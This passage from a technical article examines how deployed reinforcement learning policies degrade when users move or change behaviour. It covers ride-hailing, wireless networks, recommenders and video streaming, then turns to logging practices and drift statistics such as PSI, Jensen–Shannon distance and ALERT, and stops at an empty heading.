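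Researchers disagree about whether one general policy can replace several specialised ones. In the Samsung study, the best specialised policy always beat the general one. At Ericsson, Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, simulated link adaptation, which sets how much data to pack into each radio transmission. Their general policy matched specialised ones when every phone always had data waiting, and beat them in some other kinds of traffic. The two studies differ in both their tasks and the variety of their training conditions. The Samsung policy trained on nine patterns, whereas Demirel and colleagues randomised the training conditions extensively, a method known as domain randomisation. For radio networks, they recommend varying user locations, loads and movement in this way.

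They also warn against physically unrealistic layouts, such as hundreds of devices in a 100-metre cell. That limit is sensible for an ordinary street, but a stadium crowd could exceed it, so a designer who applies it everywhere may exclude the event that later causes problems.

### A crowd where few cars wait

*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) simulates such an event with taxi data from Shenzhen. The policies decide where 18,000 vehicles should wait between trips, and train on past demand from 4 to 10 p.m. In the test, a crowd appears between 8 and 9 p.m. in the north-eastern corner of the map, where there are usually very few requests. A car can pick up a passenger only within about 850 metres, so spare cars across town cannot serve the crowd.

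Some of the policies must keep available cars spread out. Their constraint requires the entropy of the cars' distribution, which is highest when cars are spread evenly, to be at least a set fraction of its maximum. When demand in one corner was ordinary, every policy served all requests there. When 1,300 requests arrived there, the policies with the constraint served 70% to 85% of them, while leaving cars where they were, or using either of two conventional planning methods, served 30% to 40%. The learned policy without the constraint did worst because it had matched the old demand so closely that it left almost no cars in the corner. With 5,200 requests, even the best policy served fewer than half.

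On ordinary evenings, keeping cars spread out by requiring half of the maximum entropy lowered the share of vehicles in use by less than 5% in the best case. The crowd test includes no policy retrained for those conditions, so it does not show how much of the crowd-related loss was recoverable. It also adds requests to the city's total, so it combines a spatial shift with a rise in demand.

A rise in demand alone can make a policy perform considerably worse. *On the Robustness of Controlled Deep Reinforcement Learning for Slice Placement* (Alves Esteves, Boubendir and colleagues, 2021) simulates an operator's infrastructure in which a policy places "slices", virtual networks for particular customers, on shared servers. The policy learned for about four hours with demand at 40% of capacity. Demand then jumped without warning by 10 to 80 percentage points. The table shows how far the share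 of accepted requests fell below its earlier average, both for a plain learner and for one strongly guided by a hand-written placement rule.

| Extra load | Plain learner | Learner with strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| +10 points | −3.4 points | −2.0 points |
| +40 points | −17.7 points | −7.9 points |
| +80 points | −21.7 points | −17.8 points |

The plain learner's fall at +10 was hardly larger than its normal variation of 3.1 points. At +40, the network still had a fifth of its capacity free, yet the plain learner accepted far fewer requests. At +80, demand was 120% of capacity, so part of the loss was unavoidable. Guidance did not always help. With a weak version, the fall at +80 was 29.4 points. The learners were not frozen, and no users moved in this test. The test shows why a study of spatial shift should hold the number of users fixed.

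### Tests that move users after training

A few tests from 2026 run a frozen policy on moving users or in cities where it was not trained. *ORCHID* (2026) uses drones to provide coverage to simulated users on the ground, who walk at random at up to 15 metres per second, a kind of movement absent from training. The frozen policy kept its coverage fairly steady, while coverage from drones in fixed positions fell steadily as users moved faster. This is encouraging for ordinary movement, but random walks tend to scatter people, so the test does not show how the policy would handle a crowd gathering for a concert. *SparsePilot* (2026) trained a network-planning policy in a model of Raleigh, North Carolina, and ran it in other cities without retraining. Averaged across users, the policy raised coverage by 38 percentage points over the initial network layout, but that figure does not show how far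 it fell short of a policy trained for each city.

The benefit of responding to movement also depends on how demand is spread. *DSWM* (2026) tested a drone controller on demand data from three places. In Milan, where the busiest 5% of map squares accounted for only 13% of demand, the controller scored 0.109 higher than a greedy method. In a second dataset, where that share was 22%, it scored only 0.019 higher than PPO. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it suggests that a drone gains less from moving when users are more concentrated in a few places.

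As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of a frozen policy declining as users move in a live ride-hailing service or mobile network. All the declines above come from simulations, some of which use real traffic or trip data. *RideSkill* (2026) states, in a review of earlier work, that dispatch policies need retraining for each new fleet size or demand regime, but it does not measure a live decline.

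One reason for the gap is that some large services don't freeze their policies. DiDi's system updates its location values every ten seconds, and Lyft's matching system also learns while it runs, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023). Another reason is that live experiments tend to compare two policies over the same weeks, which can show which policy is better now but not whether either has declined since its release. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind at DiDi, which ran for 28 days in five Brazilian cities with about 100,000 requests a day.

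Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues provide live evidence that a policy's advantage varies from place to place. In a two-week trial, DiDi alternated every three hours between the learned policy and a simple rule that ignores the future. Under the learned policy, driver income rose by 2.0% and 1.3% in the two largest cities. In the two smallest, it fell by 0.7% in one and rose by 0.1% in the other, and completed trips fell in both. The researchers suspect that the simple rule is already efficient where drivers and passengers are sparse.

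They also compared frozen and updated location values in a simulator, using three days of real data from each of three cities. The frozen values came from a large store of past trips, while the updated ones started at zero and changed through the day. Relative to a rule that minimises pickup distance, the frozen values raised driver income by 2.9%, 1.5% and 3.1%, and the updated values by 4.3%, 1.4% and 4.2%. Updating was better in two cities and about equal in the third. The two methods differ in other ways, and the three days contained no deliberate shift, so the comparison does not measure decline.

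### A stress test for spatial shift

An operator with a simulator of their service can measure the effect directly by moving users from one area to another, first 10% of all users, then 20%, and so on. The number of users and each user's requests should stay fixed. At each step, the operator can run three controllers on the same random layouts: the frozen policy, a policy retrained for that step, and a simple rule. The retrained policy should have the same observations, actions and learning algorithm as the frozen one. The operator can then plot the three rewards against the share of users moved.

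An invented example shows how to read the plot. A city has 100 passengers and 100 cars, and each car can serve one passenger in the district where it waits. During training, 80 passengers were in the centre and 20 near the stadium, so the frozen policy sends 80 cars to the centre and 20 to the stadium. The simple rule sends 50 cars to each district. The streets around the stadium have room for only 40 pickups.

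| Passengers moved to the stadium | Served by frozen policy | Served by simple rule | Served by retrained policy | Recoverable loss | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

The gap between the retrained and frozen curves is the recoverable loss, and the fall in the retrained curve from its starting point is the unavoidable loss. The frozen policy performs worse than the simple rule once more than 15 passengers have moved. As the number who have moved rises from 20 to 40, the frozen policy loses another 20 passengers, but the recoverable loss stays the same, so this further decline does not strengthen the case for retraining.

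This frozen policy ignores where passengers are waiting. Most real policies observe current demand and can partly adjust to it, so their curves should fall less steeply. As in the tutoring simulation, the retrained policy is only a proxy for the best one. Training it several times and testing it on new layouts is worthwhile, because Almeida and colleagues found that a policy can do very badly on new layouts even after long training on a few hundred. The plot should also show results for each area. With ten passengers moved, the frozen policy still serves 90% of passengers across the city, but only 20 of the 30 people at the stadium.

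A second run should keep users distributed as they were in training but increase their number. If the frozen policy falls behind the retrained one only in this run, it handles load poorly, and retraining it on new user locations is unlikely to help.

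## Assess changes in how users behave

An action can lose its effect because different people have arrived, or because the same people have changed their habits, tired of the action, or adapted to the policy. The reward curve can look the same in each case, but each cause alters a different part of the decision process. The table below uses the prompting app as an example and assumes that the recorded state includes everything relevant about the user.

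| Cause | Example | States | Transitions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people arrive | Night-shift workers sign up | Starting states change | Same for each type of user | Same for each type of user |
| The same people change their habits | Users adopt a new routine in summer | Later states change as a result | Change | Change if users respond differently in the same state |
| People tire of an action | Frequent prompts wear users out | More users are weary | Same, if users tire at the usual rate | Same in each state, but weary users yield less |
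| People adapt to the policy | Users learn when prompts come and silence their phones | Change with each new policy | Change with each new policy | Change with each new policy |

As with hidden user types, these distinctions are harder to draw if the state leaves out something relevant. An operator can partly separate the effect of newcomers from that of changed habits by tracking the users who were present throughout. If those users respond as before while the overall average falls, newcomers are the likelier cause. The comparison is imperfect because the users who stay are often the most enthusiastic.

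### Tiring of an action

In the Intern Health Study, medical interns grew tired of phone prompts. A policy that plans ahead can allow for such habituation by prompting less often. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes a test at Adobe with simulated tourists and 88 sights near Melbourne. Every recommendation carried a penalty of 0.2, with another 0.4 for recommending a sight the tourist had just visited. The policies had to learn how readily each tourist followed advice. A policy that planned ahead averaged a reward of 0.42, compared with 0.32 for one that always took the best immediate reward. In a run with a penalty of 0.3, the short-sighted policy made a recommendation at each of the first six steps, while the planning policy skipped every third step.

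Theocharous and colleagues chose these costs themselves rather than measuring them in real users, so the test shows that a policy can learn to hold back, but not how fast people tire.

### Fluctuating habits on a video platform

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AURO*, measured how much behaviour varies on a popular short-video platform. They used only interactions from the start of each session, so the videos a user had just watched could not explain the differences. The probability that a user returned the next day rose from about 70% in one week to 81% in the following week. The sample contained almost 1.2 million records of immediate responses from 27,285 users. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of each response rate as a percentage of its mean.

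| Response | Number in the sample | Share of records | Variation in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 208,934 | 17.6% | 5% |
| Like | 5,691 | 0.48% | 12% |
| Dislike ("hate") | 1,351 | 0.11% | 33% |
| Comment | 411 | 0.035% | 42% |
| Follow | 310 | 0.026% | 29% |

Some of this variation is probably chance. The 310 follows come to only 10 to 13 per group when split by day of the month or hour of the day. Counts that small vary by about 30% by chance, so the variation in follows is weak evidence of a shift. Chance would make the click rate vary by only about 1%, so the observed 5% is more likely to reflect a real change, though a small one. Comments were three times as frequent at 8 a.m. as at 3 a.m. or 5 a.m., but different people may be awake at those hours, so the difference could come from changed habits or a changed mix of users.

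Xue and colleagues found no clear pattern over days or hours that they could write into the policy as a rule, so they designed a policy that infers the current conditions. The policy outputs a set of numbers that a ranking formula combines with each video's scores, and its reward depends on how soon the user comes back. During training, one neural network estimates the long-run value of each state in a batch, and the algorithm ranks the states by value and divides them into four groups. A second network learns to turn each state into a short list of numbers that is similar for states in the same group and different for states in different groups. The policy receives this list as an extra input.

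The reasoning is that any change in users' behaviour will alter how well the policy performs, so estimated performance can serve as a general signal of change. An earlier method, ESCP, instead tries to identify a single hidden parameter of the environment. With the general signal, however, two changes that lower estimated performance equally may look alike even if they call for different recommendations. The estimates also require continued learning to keep up with users.

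To explore as it learns, AURO generates several variations on the policy's preferred action, all in a direction where the value is uncertain but may be high, and tries the one with the highest average estimated value. In a simulator that changed users' probabilities of leaving and returning in every episode, users came back after an average of 1.53 days under AURO and 1.71 days under the best of 11 other methods. AURO's average rose to 1.80 days without the second network and 1.87 days without exploration, so exploration mattered at least as much as inferring the current pattern.

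The gains on the live platform were much smaller. Xue and colleagues randomly divided users among four methods for two weeks, with an average of 25 million active users a day. Compared with RLUR, an earlier reinforcement learning method, AURO raised the seven-day return rate by 0.14 ± 0.09 per thousand. ESCP raised it by 0.12 per thousand, so this measure barely distinguishes them. AURO did better on immediate responses, with 8.4 per thousand more comments. Like the live ride-hailing trials, the test does not measure decline since release.

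### Forecasting a policy's value

Theocharous and colleagues followed the value of a single policy over time. An Adobe algorithm had produced a new policy for choosing promotions on the website of a large hotel and entertainment company. They then collected data from about 300,000 visits and used off-policy evaluation to estimate how often visitors would have clicked under the new policy. This method estimates one policy's reward from data collected while another was running, weighting each outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same action. If the running policy showed a promotion to 20% of visitors and the new one would show it to 80%, each click on that promotion counts four times.

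At the hotel company, the estimated click rate fell from about 10% to nearly zero over several days and then recovered most of the way. A statistical test comparing the first 100,000 visits with the next 60,000 indicated that the change was very unlikely to be due to chance. On a bank's website, the same kind of test found no difference between early and late visits. Drift therefore does not affect every marketing policy, and at the hotel company it was temporary. Because the estimates follow only one policy, they cannot separate recoverable from unavoidable loss.

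Drift makes a simple average of past performance misleading. Suppose a policy's click rate has been 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% on four successive days. The average is 7%, but if the trend continues, tomorrow's rate will be 2%. Theocharous and colleagues therefore treated evaluation as a forecasting problem. They put the off-policy estimates in time order and used ARIMA, a standard family of forecasting models, to predict the next one. On the hotel data, the typical error was 0.025, compared with 0.036 for the running average. On the bank data, which had no drift, the two methods did equally well.

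Both errors include noise in the estimates, because nobody knew the policy's true value at any moment. Forecasting also works better for gradual changes than for sudden ones. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of media coverage that rapidly changes public opinion of a product, a shift that past click rates may not predict.

### A training gap in video streaming

A policy can also encounter unfamiliar behaviour when it is first deployed, before any user has changed. This happened in a randomised trial on Puffer, a free website that Stanford researchers set up to stream live television. A streaming service sends video in short pieces and must decide how heavily to compress each one. Less compressed pieces look better but are larger, and playback stalls if they arrive late. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned viewing sessions to five algorithms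 for about eight months of 2019, without telling viewers which one they had. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams.

One of the five was Pensieve, a reinforcement learning policy trained in simulation on recorded network speeds. Another was a simple buffer-based rule, which limits the size of the next piece according to how much video the viewer has already downloaded. Yan and colleagues also built Fugu, in which a neural network predicts how long each piece will take to arrive and a conventional planner makes the choice. The network was trained on Puffer's records by supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers). SSIM, the measure of picture quality, compares the compressed picture with the original.

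| Algorithm | Time stalled (lower is better) | Picture quality, SSIM (higher is better) | Variation in quality (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| Buffer-based rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |

Pensieve delivered lower picture quality than the simple buffer-based rule. Its video stalled slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error, which was between 13% and 21% of each algorithm's stall figure. Yet Pensieve had beaten the buffer-based rule in its developers' simulations and in their small tests on real networks.

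In an earlier version of the paper, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) reproduced the kind of emulated network that Pensieve's developers had used, and Pensieve stalled less there than any other algorithm. They also trained a version of Fugu in the emulator, and it did far worse with real viewers than every other algorithm. Fugu is trained by supervised learning, so the gap between artificial and real conditions also affects methods other than reinforcement learning. The gap may be harder to close for a policy like Pensieve, because a predictor like Fugu's can be trained on records of past downloads, while a policy needs an environment that responds to its choices.

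The trial does not isolate a change in users over time. Pensieve had never trained on Puffer's viewers, so there was no earlier period when it suited them. Its training and test also differed in other ways. It was trained to achieve a high data rate, whereas the trial measured picture quality, and it did not receive the quality scores that the other algorithms used. Most of its developers' tests had used a single video, whereas Puffer streamed six television channels. The recorded network speeds do not fully explain the gap, because Yan and colleagues got similar results after retraining one of the algorithms on speeds recorded at Puffer.

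The Puffer researchers used Fugu to test for change over time. In August 2019, they compared versions of its predictor trained in February, March, April and May with one retrained every day. They found no significant difference, although with only 106 to 131 days of viewing per version, the test could have missed a moderate one. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) also reports small gains from a much longer comparison. Over almost three years, daily retraining improved picture quality by only 0.17% and cut stalled time by about 4%. Puffer therefore showed a large gap between training and deployment for Pensieve, but little sign of decline for a predictor trained on data from Puffer's own viewers.

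Reinforcement learning may still suit streaming, despite the trial's results. In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a later policy, Gelato, which ran on Puffer for more than a year. It cut stalls by 78% compared with Fugu and improved picture quality. They attribute much of this to the mix of training examples. Slow connections are rare in Puffer's records, so a random training sample includes few of the viewers most likely to suffer stalls. Their method, Plume, groups the records by their main features and gives more weight to the groups from which the policy can learn most. Data from the right population may therefore still need rebalancing before training.

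### When users adapt to the policy

Sometimes the policy itself causes the shift. People who run abusive accounts may change tactics once a platform starts enforcing its rules, and viewers may come to expect whatever a recommender usually shows them. Retraining is then harder, because each new policy changes the user behavior that the next one has to handle.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give this problem a mathematical form. In their model, the transitions and rewards both depend on the policy in use. Write J(π ∣ π′) for the reward that policy π earns from users who have adapted to policy π′. Two kinds of policy then matter:

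- A stable policy π_S is the best response to the users it produces: J(π_S ∣ π_S) ≥ J(π ∣ π_S) for every policy π.
- An optimal policy π_O earns the most once users have adapted to it: J(π_O ∣ π_O) ≥ J(π ∣ π) for every policy π.

Retraining on current data optimizes the policy for current users, so it can settle only at a stable policy. A small example from Mandal and colleagues shows why a stable policy may not be the best one. A policy takes action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise. The rewards are ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*, where ε is small and positive. For instance, *b* could be a familiar kind of video that viewers enjoy more when less familiar videos occasionally interrupt it.

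When ε = 0.2 and the policy always chooses *b*, both actions are worth 0.5, so the policy earns 0.5. It is stable because switching actions would not increase its reward. If the policy instead chooses *a* a quarter of the time, *a* is worth 0.45 and *b* is worth 0.55, for an average of 0.525. This is the highest average possible, but the policy is not stable. An algorithm that retrains on data from these users will estimate a higher reward for *b* and switch to it entirely. The advantage of *b* then disappears, and the reward falls back to 0.5.

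The recoverable loss compares policies on a fixed population, so a test on current data cannot detect gains that appear only after users adapt to a new policy. In the example, the recoverable loss is zero at the stable policy because no other policy earns more from the current users, but another policy would earn more after users had adapted to it.

Whether repeated retraining converges depends on how strongly users react to each new policy. Suppose one retraining changes the policy by 10 units, and users' reactions cause the next to change it by 5, then 2.5, and so on. The changes shrink toward zero and the policy converges. If each reaction instead leads to a larger change than the last, the policy never settles. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced this analysis for predictive models, proves that retraining converges when the data's sensitivity to the model is below a threshold.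 Above that threshold, retraining may not converge.

For reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence when the algorithm includes a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The strength of the penalty, λ, must satisfy

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p limit how much the rewards and transitions change when the policy changes how often it visits each state and takes each action. The condition is demanding. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about 2 million, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if no single reward exceeds 1. A penalty that large would overwhelm the reward, and the resulting policy would be stable but hardly useful.

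The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much weaker penalties can work. Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid in which one program steers a character towards a goal and other programs can overrule its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the other programs reacted very sharply to small changes in the first program's policy, but converged when they reacted more smoothly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence proof to a class of problems with very many states.

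Real users also take time to adapt, so data from the first days after a release may describe people who are still changing. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this by letting current behaviour depend on both the policy and earlier behaviour. One remedy is to keep each policy in place for several rounds before retraining. They propose also combining the data from all of those rounds, and retraining converged considerably faster with this method in their simulations. An operator who retrains every day on the latest data may be reacting to users' adjustment to yesterday's policy.

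*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm proven to reach the optimal policy, rather than a stable one, in a reasonable number of steps. The algorithm estimates how a small change to the policy would affect the reward once users adapted, then adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The proof again needs a penalty strong enough to outweigh users' reactions, and the policy is optimal for the reward with that penalty included. In a live service, making these estimates would require releasing many slightly different policies and waiting for users to adapt to each, which could be slow and costly.

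### Keeping preferences steady

If a recommender can change what people like, it can raise its reward by making them easier to please. Dean and Morgenstern note in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) that several researchers criticise reinforcement learning in recommendation for this reason and argue that designers should make avoiding manipulation an explicit goal.

Dean and Morgenstern study the problem in a simple model. A list of numbers *p*, of total length 1, represents a user's preferences, and a similar list *q* describes each item. The user's rating of an item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. After each recommendation, the preferences become

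p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how impressionable the user is. Liked items pull the preferences towards themselves, and disliked items push them away.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the user initially rates an item at 0.5. If the recommender shows only that item, the rating rises to 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty, but the policy has not become better at finding what the user wanted at the start. In this model, repeatedly showing any mildly liked item eventually earns almost the maximum reward. A large shift in user behaviour can therefore go unnoticed behind a rising reward curve.

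Dean and Morgenstern also use the same model to keep preferences steady, by replacing the usual reward with one that measures how close the user's preferences remain to their starting point. The recommender then mixes items so that their effects on the user's preferences cancel out. For example, a user's taste might lie midway between two kinds of film, at an angle of 30 degrees from each. Showing only one kind would draw the user's taste towards it, but showing both equally often leaves it roughly where it was. Each film then gets a rating of about 0.87, whereas repeating one kind would eventually bring ratings of nearly 1.

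This approach works only if the catalogue is varied enough to balance the pulls and the designer knows the user's initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can sometimes infer these from early reactions, even though each recommendation shifts them slightly. Their results are mathematical and include no test on real users. People may also react in the opposite way, since similar content can bore them, and a mix designed for one kind of reaction might not hold preferences steady under the other. Holding preferences steady would also serve some people badly, because they use a recommender to develop new tastes.

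## Compare current users with those in the training data

An operator can check whether users have changed by comparing records of current users with records of the users in the training data. Reward is a poor guide to this because it can rise while users' tastes shift or fall for reasons unrelated to users. Before running any statistics, the operator needs a good log and a fair choice of dates to compare.

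### What to log

A useful log has one row per decision, with the local time and these fields:

| Field | What it helps the operator see |
|---|---|
| Coarse location, such as a map square | Spatial shifts |
| Request type | Changes in what users ask for |
| User tenure, the time since sign-up | Whether newcomers or established users account for a change |
| State, exactly as the policy received it | Which situations the policy now meets |
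| Action | Whether the policy now acts differently |
| Logged propensity | How another policy might have done on the same data |
| Reward | Whether results changed along with the users |
| Software version | Whether a new release, not new users, explains a change |

Off-policy evaluation depends on the logged propensity, which is the probability with which the running policy chose its action. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that bugs and phone updates can force code changes during a trial, after which the old probabilities are hard to reconstruct. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, therefore stored the probabilities with every decision, along with random seeds and code versions. The log should record the probability actually used. When part of the Oralytics algorithm failed, the app sent prompts with probability 0.5, whatever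 the policy would have chosen.

The state needs similar care. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli et al., 2025) describes a HeartSteps deployment in which step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision. The algorithm used estimates instead, but the system did not log them and the true counts later overwrote them, so nobody could reconstruct which values the algorithm had used. In MiWaves, an app that helps young adults cut down on cannabis, developers found mid-study that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They gave the corrected code a new version number. Without it, an analyst might have mistaken the change in prompting for a change in the users.

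Version numbers also matter because a policy's actions help to produce its future inputs (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026, *OOD-RL-Bench*). If a new release prompts users more often, more of them will be weary, even if the same people use the app. Comparisons are cleanest between periods when the same version was in use.

### Choosing the reference window

The operator compares current data with a stretch of past data called the reference window. Most services have strong daily and weekly cycles, and a comparison that doesn't account for them produces frequent false alarms. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) demonstrates this with calls to a call centre. The detector was set to detect a 20% rise above the average rate, with a threshold meant to give about one false alarm a year. But nearly every weekday was at least 20% busier than the average, which included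 quiet weekends. In a typical week the alarm started on Monday and lasted until Saturday, and over the test period the detector was above its threshold about 80% of the time.

Comparing this Tuesday from six to seven in the evening with the same hour on earlier Tuesdays removes the cycle. Several earlier Tuesdays are better than one, since any single Tuesday may have been unusual, for example because of a concert. Comparing whole weeks also removes the cycle, but it can hide a change that affects only one hour.

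Yearly cycles cause the same problem. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) examines a business marketplace whose software flagged customers likely to cut their spending. Its training labels were based on comparing six months of spending with the previous six. The share of customers labelled as declining ranged from 2.4% for comparisons starting in April to 9.3% for those starting in October. Comparing each period with the same months a year earlier reduced the number of flagged accounts from 119 to 79. This method needs records that go back a year instead of six months, and it can miss a customer whose spending fell some time ago and then levelled off.

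Matching the season keeps the operator from mistaking a cycle that the policy has already trained on for something new. Seasonal change can still be harmful if the training data doesn't cover it. For a policy trained only on winter data, summer users are a user shift, even though summer comes every year.

If a policy was trained in a simulator, its current users need to be compared with both the simulated users and the real users from the first weeks after release. The first comparison measures the gap between the simulator and real use, which existed for the streaming policy Pensieve from its first day, and the second measures what has changed since release.

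### Three measures of difference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a number, such as trip length. For each value *x*, it takes the share of old trips no longer than *x* and the share of current ones, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 40% of old trips and 55% of current trips are under three kilometres, *D* is at least 0.15. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same population.

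In a service with many users, a test for differences between current users and those in the training data almost always gives a tiny p-value. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from banking, where lenders check whether their customers still resemble those used to build a credit model. With 100,000 customers, a change from 50% to 50.5% men gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, even though few bankers would care about the difference. Logs of decisions make this worse because a thousand decisions may come from only ten people, so they can't be treated as independent observations.

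The test also requires values with a natural order, which areas of a city lack. Suppose the shares of four areas change by +10, −10, +10 and −10 percentage points. *D* is 0.1 in that order, but 0.2 if the two areas whose shares grew are listed first.

The population stability index (PSI) works with unordered groups. If a share *q*_j of training users and a share *p*_j of current users belong to group *j*, then

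PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, m_j = (p_j + q_j)/2:

JS distance = √[ ½ Σ q_j ln(q_j / m_j) + ½ Σ p_j ln(p_j / m_j) ]

Take a city with three areas whose shares of users move from 50/30/20% to 30/30/40%.

| Area | Training, q | Now, p | PSI term | Midpoint, m | q ln(q/m) | p ln(p/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.102 | 0.4 | 0.112 | −0.086 |
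| Suburbs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stadium district | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.139 | 0.3 | −0.081 | 0.115 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.241 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

The PSI is 0.24. The average of the last two sums is about 0.030, and its square root gives a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.17. With base-2 logarithms the distance would be 0.21, so published values are comparable only if they use the same base. The Jensen–Shannon distance stays finite when an area has no users in one of the periods, but the PSI becomes infinite, so it helps to merge very small areas before calculating the PSI.

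Published thresholds disagree on whether a PSI of 0.24 is large. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, a common rule in banking treats values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and higher ones as substantial. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as significant. Neither rule accounts for sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a better check, which is to simulate many samples of the current size from the old shares and count how often chance alone gives a PSI as high as the observed one. For these three areas, a sample of 25 users would reach 0.24 by chance roughly one time in 20. With 10,000 users, chance would rarely produce a PSI of even 0.001.

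### Why a distance is not a loss

Both numbers describe the users, not how well the policy serves them. The next table applies the same shift in users to three hypothetical policies. It assumes that the average reward in each area stays fixed, so users do not compete for capacity.

| Reward per user in centre, suburbs and stadium district | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
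| 10, 10, 4 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| 4, 10, 10 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The PSI is 0.24 and the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.17 in every row, yet the reward stays level, falls or rises. Both measures are symmetric, so if the users later moved back, the return would score as high as the departure. If nobody moved but everyone tired of prompts, both measures would be zero while the reward fell. Even where the reward falls, neither measure shows how much of the loss retraining could recover. Finding that out takes tests on the reward and on the Q-function.

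### Changes that single columns miss

An operator who checks each field separately can miss a change in the relationship between fields. Suppose that in training all morning requests came from the suburbs and all evening requests from the centre, in equal numbers, and that the pattern later reversed. Half of all requests still come from each area and half still arrive in the morning, so the PSI is zero for both location and time. A PSI over the four combinations of area and time would detect the reversal, but with many fields there are too many combinations to count.

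Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested methods that compare whole rows. They added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The most consistent method, maximum mean discrepancy, converts each row into a long list of features that reflect combinations of fields, then compares the average lists for the old and new data. When the added changes were strong, it flagged 80.4% of the changed stretches of data and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. When the changes affected no more than 0.57% of rows, it could not reliably distinguish changed stretches from unchanged ones.

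The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, run on each column separately, raised an alarm on every stretch of data, whether or not it had changed. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to how they drew the samples and to columns that behaved like identification numbers, whose values differ between any two batches. The comparison should therefore exclude user numbers, session numbers and running counters, though they still belong in the log.

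### ALERT

Many differences in raw data do not matter to the model using the data. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) presents ALERT, a method that tries to focus on those that do. ALERT first trains a small neural network on the original data and its correct answers. It then uses the outputs of the network's upper layers as a compact representation of each record, which should keep what helps to predict the answer and drop much of the noise.

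ALERT next passes the old and new data through this network. It runs the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the PSI twice, on the raw data and on the compact representations, and combines the four results into a score for how useful retraining would be:

U = ½ [ (1 − average KS p-value) + σ(average PSI) ]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the model should be retrained.

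Despite its name, the "utility" formula measures only how different the data are, not how much better a retrained model would be. The PSI half is also rather insensitive. A PSI is never negative, so σ never drops below 0.5, and the 0.24 from the three-area city would raise it only to 0.56. For modest changes, the score depends mostly on the p-values, which shrink as samples grow.

Even so, ALERT did well in its tests. One task was to locate a Bluetooth transmitter in a park from the signal strength at 25 receivers. Leaves on the trees weaken the signals, so a model trained in one season does worse in another. Of 30 batches of data, ten came from changed conditions. ALERT caught nine of the ten and raised one false alarm among the other 20. The PSI on raw data caught two and raised 18 false alarms. In the second task, finding faults in wireless links, ALERT caught four of five changed batches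 and raised no false alarms among three unchanged ones. It took 17.2 and 3.5 seconds per check on the two datasets, while the standard tests took under half a second. The extra time hardly matters for changes that build up over weeks.

Both tasks used random forests that sort records into classes, not policies. Unlike a classifier's predictions, a policy's actions change the states it encounters next. Training ALERT's network also requires correct answers, but a policy's log contains only the reward for the action taken. A follow-up paper, *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025), presents two detectors that need no correct answers for the new data. One uses the deployed model's most confident predictions instead. The follow-up method still needs correct answers for the original data, and it was again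 tested only on random forests.

### The Composite Drift Index

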